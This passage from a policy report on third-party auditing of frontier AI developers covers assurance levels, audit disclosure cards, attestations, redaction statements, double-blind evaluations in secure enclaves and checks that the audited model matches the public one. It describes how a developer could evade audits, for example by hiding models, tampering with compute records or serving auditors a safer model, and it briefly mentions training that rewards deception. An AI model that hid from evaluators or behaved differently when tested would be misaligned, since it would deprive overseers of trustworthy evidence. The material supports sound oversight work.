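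At AAL-2, she works for months and relies mainly on direct evidence. She repeats some of Larkspur's own tests, reads records of release decisions and past incidents, and interviews staff in several departments. Someone may mention the internal model, or its name may turn up in a record of computing use. An audit at this level can expose negligence and cherry-picked test results. If Larkspur has carefully kept the model out of everything she samples, she will probably miss it.

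At AAL-3, everything the company does is in scope unless there is a reason to exclude it. The auditors stay for years, can inspect the internals of every model, and check how Larkspur uses its computing power. If Larkspur's chips ran for 100 million hours last year and its known projects account for only 88 million, the other 12 million may have gone into training a model the auditors haven't been told about. Larkspur could still fool the auditors by tampering with the system that counts the hours.

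At AAL-4, the auditors assume the developer will try to cheat. Several independently selected teams use logs that nobody can alter without leaving traces, take sample chips apart to look for tampering, and inspect buildings at short notice. They also offer rewards to employees who report hidden computing. Brundage and colleagues intend this level for uses such as checking compliance with an agreement between the United States and China.

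| Level | Duration and estimated cost | What a reader must still assume | Forecast in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | The developer's statements are true | Feasible now |
| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | The sampled areas are typical, and nobody is actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027 |
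| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Nobody has found a way to cheat that the system's designers don't know about | Possibly late 2027 |

The costs are loose estimates, and the last two dates depended on large investments starting soon. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all developers of advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. The forecast for AAL-2 looks slightly optimistic, because the developers announced the closest arrangements, METR's at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI, only in October and November. Faculty's five-year arrangement with Anthropic could last long enough for AAL-3, but AAL-3 requires funding from someone other than the developer.

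A single grade also combines aspects of an audit that can vary separately, such as access and time. The Hugging Face investigators read over a thousand raw transcripts, which is more than AAL-1 normally involves, but they had only six days. A reader learns more from those two facts than from any one level. Nobody has tested whether audits at higher levels find more problems. Many contributors to the proposal work for organisations that would carry out such audits.

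### What readers should learn about the audit

Most reporting rules do not stop a developer from restricting an audit. They are meant to let readers see the restrictions and discount the conclusion accordingly.

According to Brundage and colleagues, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, forbids tying auditors' pay to their results and lets them choose their own methods, measures and criteria for success. Auditors must disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer. Their reports should also state who did the work, what it covered, and how the developer limited access and publication.

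*Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a standard summary with six kinds of context, including the auditors' expertise and background, the audit's scope, the auditors' access and resources, and safeguards for the integrity of the process. It also asks for "obsolescence criteria", the conditions under which a result goes out of date. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends that evaluators explain why they developed a test and which situations its results apply to.

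A card for Larkspur might state that two auditors, one of whom left the company 14 months ago, tested the model now on sale for three days with its filters off. It might add that they did not examine the internal version, that Larkspur refused to show them its own break-in tests, and that the result lapses if Larkspur changes the model, its tools or its filters. Readers who knew these facts would be much less impressed by the statement "We found no evidence".

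Auditors also depend on developers' own test reports, as METR did when it judged GPT-5.6 Sol partly by scores from OpenAI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for such reports, under which developers would explain what each test includes, how they ran it and how the results affected decisions. The standard initially covers only tests of chemical and biological dangers.

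Apart from some staff time and embarrassment, these disclosures have few drawbacks. The evidence for them comes from financial auditing. Brundage and colleagues cite research suggesting that audits may improve when the terms are public, and that they do improve when lead auditors have to sign their findings. But a checklist can miss whatever its questions don't cover, and AEF-1's checklist did not reveal one METR team member's job talks with Anthropic. It would help to end with an open question about anything else a sceptical reader would want to know.

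### Attestations and refused evidence

An attestation is useful only if it is specific enough that it could be shown to be false. "We have no more capable model" lets Larkspur decide what counts as having a model and what counts as more capable. A better version would be "On March 3, no model we had trained, including unfinished ones, succeeded in more than one of 40 break-in attempts." A named executive should sign it. If an incident later shows that a stronger model existed, she cannot easily blame a misunderstanding.

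A developer can easily give even a precise attestation, which restrains it only if a false one has consequences. International auditing standards require financial auditors to collect written statements from managers, but do not let them treat those statements as sufficient evidence on their own. AI auditors should do the same, and mark each conclusion that depends on an attestation being true.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse inference if a developer refuses access without adequate justification, as financial auditors do. A financial auditor who cannot get important evidence has to qualify her opinion or decline to give one. Apollo did something similar when it declined to formally assess Claude Opus 4.6.

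If auditors must qualify their opinion when they are denied evidence they need, a developer can't get a clean report by withholding records. This rule has less force where audits are voluntary, because a developer that expects a qualified opinion can look for a more accommodating auditor or skip the audit.

### Redaction statements and published disagreements

In the example at the start of this section, Larkspur's power to delete findings raised the reader's estimate of the danger from 2% to 12%. If the auditor could always publish a statement that something important was missing, the estimate would return to about 2%, because Larkspur could no longer delete a bad finding unnoticed. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends terms of this kind. The developer would have a narrow right to redact sensitive information, while the auditor would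 keep editorial control and say whether any redaction mattered to her conclusions.

Readers also need to know that the auditor was free to write the statement. METR and Redwood did not have that freedom in their October summary on OpenAI, so readers could infer nothing from their silence. An auditor should therefore publish the relevant contract clause alongside her findings.

The usual statement that no redaction affected the conclusions can also hide the removal of evidence for them. When Larkspur removed the number of training episodes its auditor had examined, her conclusion stayed the same, but readers lost their main reason to believe it. A redaction statement should cover both the conclusions and the evidence for them. Even then, readers have to trust the auditor's judgement about what matters. Brundage and colleagues would send disputes over redactions to arbitration and give the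 full report to the company's board.

An auditor can make some deletions obvious by publishing her questions and measures before she starts. If Larkspur's auditor had announced that she would report how many of 40 break-in attempts succeeded, the company could not have quietly removed the sentence saying that two did. This is accepted good practice in science, but it suits planned tests better than investigations, where the most important question may emerge halfway through.

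Redaction statements don't cover changes in tone, such as those in the Hugging Face report. Brundage and colleagues suggest documenting a company's responses and including them in the final record where appropriate. Larkspur could then argue in an appendix that "serious" was too strong a word, and readers could decide whether they agreed. Engineers may comment less freely if they expect their remarks to be published, so it might be enough to include only those that led an auditor to change the wording for reasons other than factual error.

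Charnock and colleagues also propose that the developer publish a follow-up report on which recommendations it will adopt. METR's review of the gpt-oss experiments set a partial precedent, because readers learned how many of METR's recommendations OpenAI had adopted. These precedents show that developers can accept such rules, but not how much the rules improve audits.

### Testing a model without revealing the questions

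An auditor who tests a model through the developer's API shows the developer her questions. The company could then train the model on them, even by accident, and later tests with the same questions would partly measure memory. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in about half of 31 models. An auditor could keep her questions secret by running the model on her own computers, but developers rarely hand over the weights of their best models.

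AVERI and Google tried another way in the pilot that Google announced in August 2026. Both sides sent their secrets into a secure enclave, where the chip encrypts everything in memory so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. The chip also signs a fingerprint of the software inside, a string of characters that changes if anyone alters the code. Each side checks that fingerprint against the one it expects before sending anything. As *auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* explains, an outsider can then verify which code ran instead of relying on a promise about how someone handled the data.

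The software could still leak secrets if someone wrote it to do so. Google's code for running the model could, for example, copy AVERI's questions to another computer. Each side would ideally read the other's code, but the code may contain trade secrets too. The method that Trask and colleagues describe lets each side black out parts of its code if a tool confirms that the hidden parts use only approved operations. These would include adding two tables of numbers but not opening a network connection.

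Google supplied the weights of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model from 2025, and the code to run it, and hosted the enclave on its own cloud. AVERI tested the model with questions about dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. MLCommons, a group that develops AI benchmarks, had kept these questions in reserve, and no model had ever processed them. AVERI encrypted and decrypted the questions and answers, and its staff judged the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own questions. Software from the nonprofit OpenMined coordinated the exchange. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* confirms that Google saw neither the questions nor the answers, and that neither outside tester saw the weights.

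**What AVERI had to trust.** The technical report supports a weaker claim than *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), which says that Google can cryptographically verify that both sides' material stays private. Google's code relied on proprietary components that the team could not replace in time, so AVERI could not inspect all of it or check it against the list of approved operations. Google disclosed this to AVERI, which accepted it. Outsiders also cannot rebuild the exact version of the enclave's operating system from its public source code, and Google's own services signed and verified the fingerprint.

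An enclave is supposed to protect its users unless the cloud provider and the chip maker collude against them. In this pilot, Google was both the cloud provider and the developer being tested. A cloud owned by neither side would have been more convincing, but Google would then have had to trust another company's machines with its weights.

Google had to trust the same chips, and trust that AVERI's code would not leak the model's weights. It also had to trust AVERI's judgement, because it could not see the answers and so could not object if AVERI marked a harmless one as dangerous. AVERI could reduce that problem by having a second auditor grade a random sample of the answers.

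Enclaves can also fail in practice. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes a security review of Meta's system for processing WhatsApp messages with AI inside enclaves. The reviewers found 28 issues, eight of which could have let attackers bypass the privacy protections. Meta's system differs from Google's, but the review shows that an enclave's security depends heavily on the software around the chip.

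Encryption adds less than 5% to the computing needed, according to Trask and colleagues, and most of the effort goes into legal agreements and code review. Scaling up will be harder, because the pilot used one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and a model with a trillion parameters needs about 1,000 gigabytes even at one byte per parameter. That would take at least 13 such chips, all exchanging encrypted data. The pilot was still an advance on a 2024 trial by Anthropic and the British institute, which used an old public model and five questions from a public dataset.

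### Confirming that the public gets the same model

The enclave kept Google from seeing the test questions, but Google still chose which model to send. Trask and colleagues describe no check that it was the model behind Google's public service. There is no sign that it was different, but a less honest developer could send a safer version to get a good result.

From AAL-2 upwards, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check that the tested model matches the public version, for instance by comparing the two models' statistical signatures. Suppose Larkspur's auditor repeatedly asks each version for a random number between 1 and 100. If the tested model answers 37 in 30% of attempts and the public version does so in 22%, she needs about 470 attempts with each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Using many such questions would make the comparison much more sensitive.

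She should not use her secret test questions for this, because sending them to the public service would reveal them to Larkspur. She should also use ordinary customer accounts, because a developer could make its service behave better only for accounts it knew belonged to auditors. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars did something similar, detecting official emissions tests and cutting pollution only during them.

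A stricter method is to compute a fingerprint of the weights during the audit and require the public servers to produce the same one. This would detect even a tiny change, but the developer would have to run its public service on hardware that can prove which weights it is using. Brundage and colleagues include hardware checks of this kind only at AAL-4.

A model's behaviour can change even if its weights stay the same. Larkspur might loosen a filter, give the model a new tool, change its standing instructions or send some requests to a cheaper model. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift, and propose that each conclusion state the conditions it depends on and lapse, or drop to a lower level, when one of them changes. Similarly, an aviation company has to apply to amend its certificate when it no longer meets the requirements. But AI systems change far more often than airlines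 do, and developers would soon stop asking for certificates if every small update cancelled them. Auditors have not agreed on which changes are large enough to require another test.

### What chemical weapons inspectors may not see

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, addresses a similar conflict between secrecy and inspection. A member state that suspects another of cheating can request a "challenge inspection" of a site there. Under the Convention's rules on managed access, the inspected state may protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. It can remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to checking for listed chemicals. It can also ask inspectors to enter only a certain number of buildings, which the inspectors choose.

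In return, the state must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it has shielded is unrelated to the suspected violation. It might lift part of a cover, or let inspectors look into a room from the doorway. The inspectors must assess in their final report how much access and cooperation they received.

That duty to offer other proof would carry over well to AI. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether Larkspur's training rewarded deception, and Larkspur refuses to show her all its training environments. It could let her pick 5% of them at random to inspect. She could also write a search and watch Larkspur run it, seeing only the number of matches. This resembles a chemical test that reports only whether a listed substance is present. Apollo's terms list the grounds on which OpenAI may refuse to share a record, and auditors could ask for a clause requiring the developer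 to offer an alternative whenever it refuses.

The search would be less reliable than the chemical test. Any competent laboratory can identify a nerve agent by its known structure, but deception has no agreed signature, so a count of zero could mean that the search was poor. Hidden software is also easier to move than a production line, since a developer can copy a model to other machines in hours.

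The treaty also binds states, while a developer usually admits auditors under a contract it negotiated. Even so, no state requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years. Governments have held practice inspections, but these cannot show whether a state with something to hide would offer honest alternatives.

### Matching mechanisms to forms of control

The table covers the six forms of control from the beginning of this report, along with the choice of model and advance access to the test questions.

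| What the developer controls | What can limit it | Main cost | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who audits | Assignment by a third body, pooled payment, disclosure of conflicts | The developer loses its choice of auditor, and few are qualified | Gujarat's auditors became more accurate under a package that included assignment, central payment and repeat checks |
| Scope | A stated assurance level, a list of exclusions, freedom to follow new leads | Longer audits that expose more secrets | Cases show the problem, but nobody has tested the remedy |
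| Evidence | Random samples, adverse inference after a refusal, computing records, managed access | Staff time and some risk of leaks | The Hugging Face investigators learned more after OpenAI widened its search, though they also had more time |
| Advance sight of the questions | A secure enclave | Legal work and code review | Two tests of one small Google model |
| Which model the auditor tests | Comparison of outputs, fingerprints of the weights, results that expire | New checks after each important change | Mostly proposals |
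| Which staff speak | Interviewees drawn at random, private interviews | Staff time and some risk of leaks | No experiment at AI developers |
| Timing and duration | A minimum period, continuous access, unannounced checks | Money and disruption | Surprise inspections found no more problems in Danish hospitals but apparently did in Indian drug factories |
| Publication | No editorial control, redaction statements, publication of the developer's objections | Embarrassment and disputes over secrets | Several METR reports show that redaction statements are workable |
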